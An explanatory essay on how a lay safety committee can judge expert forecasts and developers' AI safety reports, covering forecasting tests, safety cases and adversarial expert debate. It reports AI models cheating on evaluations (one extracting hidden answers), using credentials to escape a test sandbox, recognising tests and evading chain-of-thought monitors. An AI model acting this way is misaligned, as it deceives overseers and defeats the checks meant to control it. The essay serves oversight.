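In 2003, Sandroni showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration. His theorem covers any test that gives a verdict by a fixed date and is unlikely to fail someone who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass such a test with the same high probability if he knows the test and can randomise his forecasts. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if he can treat it as a random choice among tests of this kind.

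Suppose an examiner tests a forecaster on a single day, and the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain. The examiner can't fail him for rain or for sunshine, because either rule would fail an honest expert half the time when the true chance was 50%. So anyone who says 50% passes, including someone who knows nothing about the weather. Sandroni's theorem shows that testing over more days doesn't remove this problem.

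*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) dropped the fixed date. Its result covers tests that can reject a forecaster at any finite time, provided they rarely reject correct forecasts and don't use his predictions about what would follow from data nobody has seen yet. Shmaya (2008) showed that the same problem remains without the finite time limit if the examiner uses only the forecasts actually made.

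These conditions also suggest a solution, which is to ask in advance for predictions about several possible futures. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. Such tests may not be practical, though. Foster and Vohra warn that one of them can take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

The committee can still borrow the idea. Before the next security test, it could ask its adviser how dangerous she would consider the model if it passed and if it failed. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a similar pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 8 experts and 10 skilled forecasters predicted how fast AI would progress given each of several hypothetical test results.

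These theorems prove that a method of cheating exists, but it may be far too complicated to use, so a board shouldn't conclude that every well-calibrated adviser is a fraud. Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if he could also factor large numbers quickly, which nobody knows how to do with an ordinary computer. The theorems do show that when a forecaster is tested alone, passing even a long test doesn't prove knowledge.

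### Comparing experts with each other

An examiner who also has a competent expert's forecasts is harder to fool. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, while another says 90% on some days and 10% on others, and it rains as often as the second forecaster predicts. The first may look calibrated over the whole period, but the examiner can check only the days when the second said 90%. It rained on nine-tenths of those days, so the first forecaster's 50% was too low for them.

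In 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart turned this idea into a test called cross-calibration. It groups occasions by what the other experts forecast and checks whether each expert is calibrated within each group. Given enough time, an expert who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the others do. If such an expert is present, an expert who doesn't know the true probabilities fails, except when those probabilities belong to a set that is small in a technical sense.

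Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a simpler comparison in the same year. For each expert, the examiner multiplies the probabilities that the expert gave to what happened, and favours whoever has the larger product. In the four-question example, the bold forecaster's product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.05, and the hedger's is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.11. The results are therefore about twice as likely under the hedger's probabilities, which is weak evidence in his favour.

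The theorem assumes that one of two experts knows the true probabilities. An examiner who knows nothing about the subject can then use the test to identify that expert by a fixed date, with as much confidence as the examiner wants. The exception is when the two experts' forecasts are nearly the same, but then it hardly matters whom the committee trusts.

A comparative test is only reliable if at least one of the experts knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that if none of them does, they can all pass the test with false forecasts, even without coordinating. So a contest between the chief executive and the head of safety can show the committee which of them forecasts better, but the winner might still be a poor forecaster.

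### Cooke's method

The committee can test its experts without waiting for their forecasts to play out by asking them questions whose answers somebody already knows. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, developed the best-known version of this approach and described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and many other risks.

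In the usual version, each expert answers about ten calibration questions from the field and the questions the client cares about. For each quantity, she gives a middle estimate and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The analyst then scores her on how well her ranges match the known answers and on how narrow they are, since anyone can capture the true values by giving enormous ranges. Her weight is the product of the two scores, and an expert with very poor calibration gets no weight. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' answers to the client's questions.

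Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value on only four of ten questions. If her ranges were as reliable as she claims, she would do this badly in only about one in 7,000 such tests, so the committee can reasonably ignore her confidence about other things.

Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that supporters had judged the method on the same questions used to set the weights, which makes it look more accurate than it is. When he held some questions back, the weighted average no longer clearly beat a simple average. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 newer studies. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of them on the original questions, and in 26 when the researchers set the weights on some questions and tested them on the rest. This is good evidence that the weights are useful, though Cooke invented the method he was testing.

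Experts who do well on calibration questions may still be poorly calibrated about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Volcano experts can be tested on past eruptions, but there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. The committee could have someone write questions based on unpublished test results from the company's older models, to see how well its adviser and the professor judge the limits of their own knowledge of such models. Employees who had already seen the results would have an unfair advantage, and the test would provide little evidence of whether anyone can estimate a 0.1% risk.

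### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the 1980s, after noticing that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and waited to see what happened.

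In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock reported that the experts he studied did little better than chance on average, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue. Those whom journalists consulted most often tended to be more overconfident, so a board shouldn't take fame as a sign of accuracy.

Foster and Vohra quote some of Tetlock's figures on ten-year forecasts. Optimists gave an average probability of 65% to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time. Pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Tetlock also found that "foxes", who draw on many perspectives, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea. (He took the names from an essay by Isaiah Berlin.)

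Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011, he, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues identified a small group of volunteers who kept beating everyone else, and called them superforecasters. A 2015 study by Mellers's team found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

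The best computer programs now forecast roughly as well as superforecasters. Harford reports that on ForecastBench, a continuing comparison, superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A lay overseer can therefore get a cheap second set of forecasts, and ask what an expert adds if her own are no better. A board that oversees an AI developer should presumably use a system built on another company's model.

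### The record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has the longest record of forecasts about AI by both experts and superforecasters. In 2022 it asked 169 people from the two groups about threats to humanity, including short-term questions it could later score. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the first 38 questions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four events that happened.

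| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This is useful to a committee because it can take a median without judging who the best forecaster is.

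The Institute now surveys a standing panel, and the pattern has continued. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

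Something similar happened in spring 2026 with METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long the best 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

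Some groups have forecast AI progress better, so the committee shouldn't simply raise every forecast a little. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined 421 people's predictions for 2025. Most of them expected AI to advance quickly. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on a very hard mathematics test (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and too high on a test of fixing software (88%, against 80.9%). But they expected a score of 62% on a cybersecurity test where models reached 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. That one surprise proves little, since events with a 30% chance happen often. Still, in both cases the forecasters underestimated danger in an area that a safety committee cares about a lot.

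In the 2022 tournament, the Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. This is the tournament's most awkward result for an overseer, because the committee could not have decided whether to believe the optimists or the pessimists by picking out the best forecasters.

### Why rare disasters are different

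Suppose one expert puts the chance of a serious failure at 0.1% per release and another puts it at 1%. The company and its competitors then make 100 similar releases without a serious failure. The probability of that record is 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰) if the first expert is right and 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) if the second is. The record is only about 2.5 times as likely under the first estimate, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

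A committee that began with no preference between them should now be about 71% confident in the first. The record would have to reach about 330 clean releases to be 20 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, and by then the newest models would have little in common with the earliest.

Brier scores don't help either. Over those 100 releases, one expert scores 0.000001 and the other 0.0001, and an adviser who said there was no risk would score a perfect 0. Foster and Vohra describe the same problem in finance, where a fund manager can look good for years while hiding the chance of a huge loss, for example by earning a steady income from selling insurance against a market crash.

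Tetlock accepts this limit. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The median answer was 1% if progress was rapid and 0.08% if it was slow, but nobody will be able to score these forecasts in time to use them.

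The committee also can't score forecasts about the option it rejects, whether that is release or delay. AI forecasters may not help much here. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and it isn't clear how much they have improved since.

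### Questions the committee can score

Some general questions about AI risk can be answered within a year or two. The Institute's panel forecast how much cybercrime Americans would report to the FBI in 2026. The median expert expected $25 billion if AI progressed slowly and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. The panel also gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2028.

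Questions about the company's own model are more useful, particularly if the answers depend on whatever the experts disagree about. Before it votes, the committee could ask the chief executive, the head of safety, its adviser and the professor for forecasts such as these:

- Will outside testers get the model to give usable help with growing a dangerous virus within two weeks?
- In the next 1,000 test runs, how many times will the model try to reach a computer system that it has no permission to use?
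- If the safety team fixes a known flaw, will the flaw reappear in a fresh set of tests a month later?
- Will an outside laboratory that repeats the company's cybersecurity test get a score within five points of the company's own?

The committee should also write down who will settle each question and by what rule. Nobody whose forecast is at stake should decide the answer. On 12 June 2026, two days after the Institute's survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order closely resembled the restriction the panel had forecast, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. The 2025 survey had to drop a question about OpenAI's rating of its models' powers of persuasion because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

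Forecasts on a short-term question can distinguish between the experts much faster than the absence of disasters can. Suppose the head of safety gives an 80% chance that the outside testers will succeed, and the chief executive gives 20%. Whether the testers succeed or fail, one forecast will have given that result four times the probability the other did. This test takes two weeks. Equally strong evidence that the risk of disaster per release is 0.1% rather than 1% would require about 150 releases without a disaster.

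The testers' result could also change the decision. The chief executive puts the avoidable risk at 0.02% and the head of safety puts it at 0.3%. If the committee trusts them equally, the average is 0.16%, above its threshold of 0.1%, so it should delay. If the testers fail, the committee should become 80% confident in the chief executive, which lowers the average to 0.076%, and it should release. If they succeed, it should become 80% confident in the head of safety, which raises the average to 0.244% and strengthens the case for delay. This assumes that whoever predicts the testers' result correctly is also right about the risk. The 2022 tournament gives no reason to expect that accuracy on short-term questions generally carries over in this way, so the committee should first ask both of them, in writing, whether the testers' result would change their risk estimates, and by how much.

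## Reading a developer's safety report

Before they vote, the committee's members will receive many documents about the new model, and the company will have written most of them.

A developer's longest safety report is usually the system card, which it publishes with a model to describe how it tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it added. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes reading a 244-page card from Anthropic for an upgrade that came six weeks after the previous upgrade. Developers also revise their cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum about GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October, three weeks after the company published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The addendum has its own sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), mental health and whether the models obey restrictions.

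A card's capability results describe the worst a model could do if nothing stopped it, and its safeguard results describe how reliably the company's filters and monitoring would stop it. Some developers add a plain summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating in cybersecurity means the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. A lay director can follow that, though the company chose what to put in the summary.

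### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that, unlike a collection of test results, a safety case requires the developer to say why the results are enough. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and then it goes to the decision-maker, such as a board. The reader should presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces her otherwise.

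In the invented case, management gives the committee a safety case about one danger, that someone without laboratory training could use the model to grow a dangerous virus. It is what Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call an inability argument, meaning that the model couldn't cause the harm even if nothing restrained it. (For more capable models, developers may have to argue instead that safeguards will hold, or that the model can be trusted.)

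| Part | What the company writes | What a lay reader can test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For one year after release on the company's website, the model won't enable an untrained person to grow a dangerous virus. | Whether this is the release the chief executive proposes. If other firms may retrain the model, the case doesn't cover them. |
| Argument | An untrained person would need help with at least one of four laboratory steps, and the model can't do tasks that stand for those steps. | Whether the claim follows if every statement is true. |
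| Evidence | The model failed all 300 attempts at the tasks, even after extra training on them. | Who marked the attempts, and whether the company tested the version it will release. |
| Assumption | The people who listed the four steps are about as inventive as real attackers. | Partly. Members can ask how many people spent how long on the list. |
| Assumption | The tasks are no harder than the real steps. | Not without a biologist. |
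| Assumption | The extra training brought out everything the model can do. | Not without a machine-learning specialist. |
| Assumption | The model won't become much more capable during the year. | Partly. Members can ask what updates and tools the company plans. |

The assumptions behind a company's risk estimate can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose the company puts the risk at 0.01%, but the committee thinks there's a 10% chance that some assumption is wrong and that, if one is, the risk is 2%. The overall risk is then about 0.21%, about twenty times the company's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that an assumption is wrong.

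A safety case is also an argument about the level of risk, but the committee's decision depends on how much of that risk three more months would remove. The members should ask the head of safety which rows of the table would change in that time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind. It makes eight numbered claims about the danger that the company's models will act against its intentions in high-stakes settings. One is that undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". This rests on four smaller claims, each of which is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weaker reasons can add up to a stronger conclusion, but only if they could fail separately. If models had learned to hide their faults, both Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones could be misleading. A director could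 raise this problem after reading just the contents page, but she would find it much harder to judge the seventh claim, that the company has thought about the threats well enough.

### Six questions, in order

1. What exactly does the developer claim? In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company writes: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." That is a statement about a search, so its value depends on how hard people looked. It would be a mistake to read it as a claim that no such jailbreak exists.

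2. For which use? Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an AI agent "without the additional safeguards we apply in production", and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The product may do better than this result suggests, because it has those safeguards. The opposite can happen too. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it measured safety at the model's lowest reasoning settings, which represent most use, and capability at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but the safety scores then reveal little about a user who turns the reasoning up.

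3. What result would prove the claim false? In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that its measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its research. An outsider can at least try to check a number like that. In November, thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cited an estimate by METR, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times and possibly by up to 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, but he thought it left Anthropic unable to rule out the threshold with confidence. He also complained that the card for Mythos 5.2 gave no score that would have crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons. No expert team's plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a reader can't tell whether 4 would have mattered.

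4. What did nobody test? A developer's list of improvements is a good place to look. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announces that alignment testing now covers longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, "though it still has limits". Earlier models presumably had less testing of those things. Versions can also go untested. According to thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI tests its Pro version, the same model with far more computing power per answer, separately only where it thinks the difference matters.

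5. Who ran the test? The Opus 5.5 card reports that "external testing produced findings consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion about research acceleration. METR (2026) gives the details of its own part in that testing. It had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. It didn't try to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR did the work unpaid, which removes one source of bias. The phrase "external testing" is accurate, but a reader could easily imagine something more thorough. (Arranging a stronger outside check is a separate job.)

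6. What has changed since? Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a list of corrections two days after publication. Most were trivial, but one concerned the description of a set of safeguards. Ratings change too. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supported its safety by comparing it with Fable 5, which the company had rated a "very low" alignment risk. By September, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic rated the risk "low rather than very low", so anyone relying on the July comparison should have reread it. The standard itself may also change. The Opus 4.8 card described new wording for the biological and chemical weapons threshold as a clarification, but thezvi points out that Anthropic's own policy called it a revision, and that the new threshold is harder to reach.

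### What 300 clean trials can show

From the 300 failed attempts in the virus case, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A model with a 1% success rate would still fail all 300 attempts about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials when none has succeeded. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a success. Testing alone therefore can't establish that a risk is very small. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that aims to show that the yearly probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. Direct evidence for that would take about 30 million years of use without such an event, so the safety case has to rely almost entirely on argument.

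Occasional failures raise the limit. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded on 39 of 40 attempts to speed up a web app. The failure rate in that sample is 2.5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 11% at the same level of confidence.

A 1% success rate may be too high if people can keep trying. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the trials represent real use. If the company's testers each typed one polite request, while a real attacker would spend weeks rewording his, 300 trials, or even 30,000, could miss the danger.

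### How one test gave 11, 71 and over 270 hours

A single test can also produce very different figures. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a time horizon is a length of human work, not how long the model can run without stopping. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

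The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
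| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

For example, a model might make ten attempts at some long tasks, succeeding honestly in three, failing in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. The 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, and longer if it counts as success.

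The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the claim being tested. If the chief executive says that the model can do long projects honestly, cheating should count as failure. But if the committee is worried that the model could get round controls, a successful cheat is a warning sign, and scoring it as failure makes the model look less capable than it is. The members should ask for the result under each reasonable rule and check whether their decision would change.

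METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model's abilities weren't significantly beyond those of its rivals. METR also disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, although OpenAI changed none. It warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

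### From a benchmark to a claim

An undisputed figure may still not support the claim it accompanies. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of 448 graduate-level science questions, on which experts with doctorates score only 65%.

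A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence of ability in specialised science generally, because the test leaves out subjects such as medicine and has no open-ended questions. It is very little evidence that the model reasons like a graduate student.

The brief lists five things that can go wrong when a test score is used to support a claim. The test may leave out important cases, or disagree with an established measure. It may measure something else, such as skill at taking tests. Its results may not hold in other settings, and people may do harm by acting on them. A lay reader can spot a missing subject fairly easily but will probably need an expert to tell whether a test measures reasoning or memory.

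GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in the model's training data (a problem called contamination), so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra's result on the second test is better evidence of real skill than its perfect score on ExploitBench.

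Salaudeen and colleagues are mostly concerned with companies that exaggerate a model's abilities on the basis of a good score. In a safety report, a developer can make the opposite mistake and claim that a model is harmless because it scored badly. A model that fails a written virology exam might still be able to tell someone why his cell culture died, and that could be the help he needed.

### When the model recognises the test

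Tests are good evidence only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the new Claude models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict what they will do in the real world.

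The same article gives results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed test environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a huge improvement if the newest model has learned to respect limits, but much less of one if it has learned to recognise this kind of test. Readers can't tell which is true from the percentages. Anthropic also monitors training, examines transcripts of internal use and studies the model's inner workings, which may help to distinguish the two explanations.

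OpenAI has the same difficulty, and acknowledges in the card for GPT-6 Astra that awareness of tests limits what its alignment results show. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness, according to a passage from its card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That reasoning is one of the main places where a developer can notice that a model suspects a test.

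Clean results are weaker evidence if a flawed model can recognise the tests. In the earlier example, clean results on the company's tests for the suspected flaw cut the committee's probability from 9% to about 2%. Suppose that a flawed model has a 75% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well because of it, and otherwise passes 20% of the time, as before. It then passes 80% of the time overall (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2), almost as often as a sound model, which passes 90% of the time. Clean results then cut the probability only to about 8%. Running the same tests again won't help if the model recognises them every time.

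Good results can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse faults. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether they have without deep access to a company's internal systems.

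The committee can ask how often the model mentioned being tested, whether it behaved worse when it didn't mention this, and what the company found by monitoring real use in its own offices. The answers won't cover a model that recognises tests without mentioning them.

### Looking for what the argument leaves out

People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite this confirmation bias. Clymer and colleagues cite her for a related problem, which is that people who write safety cases often leave out important dangers and evaluators may not notice.

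The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the case as paperwork, and it missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Many of the hazards it listed were still marked unresolved, which a careful reader could have noticed without knowing how an aircraft works. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that people would look for what could go wrong.

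Clymer and colleagues want both documents. The developer would write the safety case and independent experts would write a risk case against it, with at least as much expert effort behind the second as the first. (How lay people should judge between opposing experts is a large subject of its own.)

A less demanding version is to tell the reviewer to look for defeaters, which are facts that would make a step of the argument fail if they were true. The committee would ask its adviser for every way she can find that the virus case could fail, rather than whether she finds it convincing. She might point out that a user could combine the model with a specialised biology program that does the one step the model can't. The company would have to answer each defeater in writing, by running a new test, narrowing the claim or admitting that the risk remains. The members could then see which defeaters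 the company hasn't answered, even though they can't judge every answer.

This addresses the bias that Leveson criticizes better than it addresses the missing dangers, because a reviewer can also overlook a danger. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. A short list of defeaters is reassuring only if the adviser had the time, access and skill to find more, so the committee should ask her how long she looked and what the company wouldn't show her.

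## Having experts argue before lay judges

If the committee's adviser finds a flaw in the safety case and the company replies that it has fixed it, the members still have to decide who is right. Courts handle such disputes by letting each side attack the other's case in front of the judge. This can help a judge who knows less than either side, because understanding a mistake that someone has pointed out is often much easier than finding it.

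### Evidence the judge can check

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study advisers who can hide evidence but can't forge it.

Sometimes the committee needs only one such adviser. Suppose the company has run ten security tests, and the chief executive can choose which results to show. If he shows only seven passes, the members should assume that the model failed the other three tests, since he would have shown those results if the model had passed. He therefore gains nothing by hiding a result.

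This works only if the members know that there were ten tests and that he wants to release the model. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the judge isn't sophisticated or well informed, competition between interested parties generally isn't enough to reveal all the information. For example, the head of sales might also know about the three failures, but she wants the release too.

The exception most useful to a lay judge is when the parties have sufficiently opposed interests. The head of safety wants a delay, so she will show the failures. The chief executive will show the passes, so even credulous members will see all ten results.

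Having experts argue before lay judges brings out a fact only if the two sides disagree about it. If both would be embarrassed to admit that someone tested the wrong version of the model, neither will mention it. The method also fails if the head of safety can't see the test logs, or if the chief executive buys her silence with a bigger budget.

### Experts who can only give opinions

Nobody can prove most of what the committee wants to know, such as how much three more months would reduce the risk. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the single-adviser model to two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn. The overseer knows how biased each expert is.

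A lay judge who consults two experts biased in the same direction learns no more than she would from the less biased one alone. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, unless both are extremists.

The earlier example about how widely to release the model shows why. The chief executive wants a release 0.1 wider than the best one. Suppose the head of safety wants one 0.1 narrower. The chief executive names a breadth, and the head of safety either accepts it or names a lower one. The committee ignores any objection that would cut his figure by less than 0.2, because she would like a cut that small even when his figure is the best one.

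Suppose the best breadth is 0.7. If he says 0.7, she can accept it or object and get 0.5. She wants 0.6, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to object. If he says 0.8, she can object and get 0.6, which is worse for him than the 0.7 he would have got by telling the truth.

He has a reason to be honest whenever the best breadth is above 0.2. Below that, the committee cannot make a big enough cut, so it learns only that the best breadth is between 0 and 0.2. Its average loss across all cases is about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 when it hears only the chief executive. With biases of 0.3 in each direction, neither expert alone could tell the committee anything useful, but together they reduce its loss from 0.083 to 0.018. At biases of 0.5 or more, the committee learns nothing from this arrangement.

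Krishna and Morgan prove that one statement from each expert can't reveal the truth in every case. They add in the published version of *A model of expertise* (2001) that a longer debate with rebuttals may do so when the experts have opposing biases.

These results depend on the experts knowing the truth and not making deals. If the head of safety can be honestly wrong, a large objection might simply be a mistake. If she has agreed to accept 0.8 in return for more staff, the committee will take her silence as confirmation.

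When a decision has several parts, the committee can also ask each expert about a part in which they have no stake. Suppose it must decide both how widely to release the model and how long to keep records of what users ask it. The chief executive wants a wide release but has no stake in the records, and the head of safety wants the records kept for a long time but has no stake in how widely the model is released. The committee can ask the chief executive about the records and the head of safety about the release, and believe both.

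In *Multiple referrals and multidimensional cheap talk*, Battaglini (2002) proves that full honesty is generally possible in such cases, however large the conflict of interest. According to an earlier version of the paper, in the simplest case it is enough that the experts report at the same time and that their biases don't lie along the same line. If both experts cared only about breadth, for example, there would be no neutral question to ask either of them.

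Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2016) show in *Robustness of Full Revelation in Multisender Cheap Talk* that limits on what the overseer can decide may also prevent full honesty, because they leave her fewer ways to respond to a suspicious report. A committee that can only approve or delay, for example, would probably get better advice if it could also approve a small trial or attach conditions.

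### The science court

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a formal version of such a contest, which became known as the science court. A presidential task force developed the proposal in the 1970s.

1. Officials choose a technical dispute that affects a government decision, and appoint an expert advocate for each side.
2. Each advocate lists factual claims, and the other accepts or challenges each one.
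3. The advocates argue about the challenged claims and cross-examine each other. The judges are scientists, but not specialists in the disputed question.
4. The judges write down what is known and what isn't, without recommending a policy. According to *Proposed Science Court*, their findings would stand only until new evidence appeared.

*Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (Pamuk, 2022) recounts that the idea of a science court was popular and had President Ford's support. But Gavi's *Could 'Science Courts' help build public trust?* reports that the federal court was never set up. The name was unhelpful because it reminded critics of the trial of Galileo.

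The plan to keep facts separate from values caused more serious trouble. In 1976, Minnesota tried to use a science court in a dispute over a high-voltage power line across farmland. The farmers rejected it as a ploy to give power to unelected experts, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024). Their objection is understandable, since scientists could have found that the line was unlikely to make anyone ill without considering whether the farmers should have to put up with it.

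Zeynep Pamuk, a political scientist, would keep the contest but replace the scientists judging it with a jury of citizens, who would question the experts and give non-binding advice on the policy itself. *Judging the Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that many jurors would arrive with opinions already formed and that legislators could ignore their advice.

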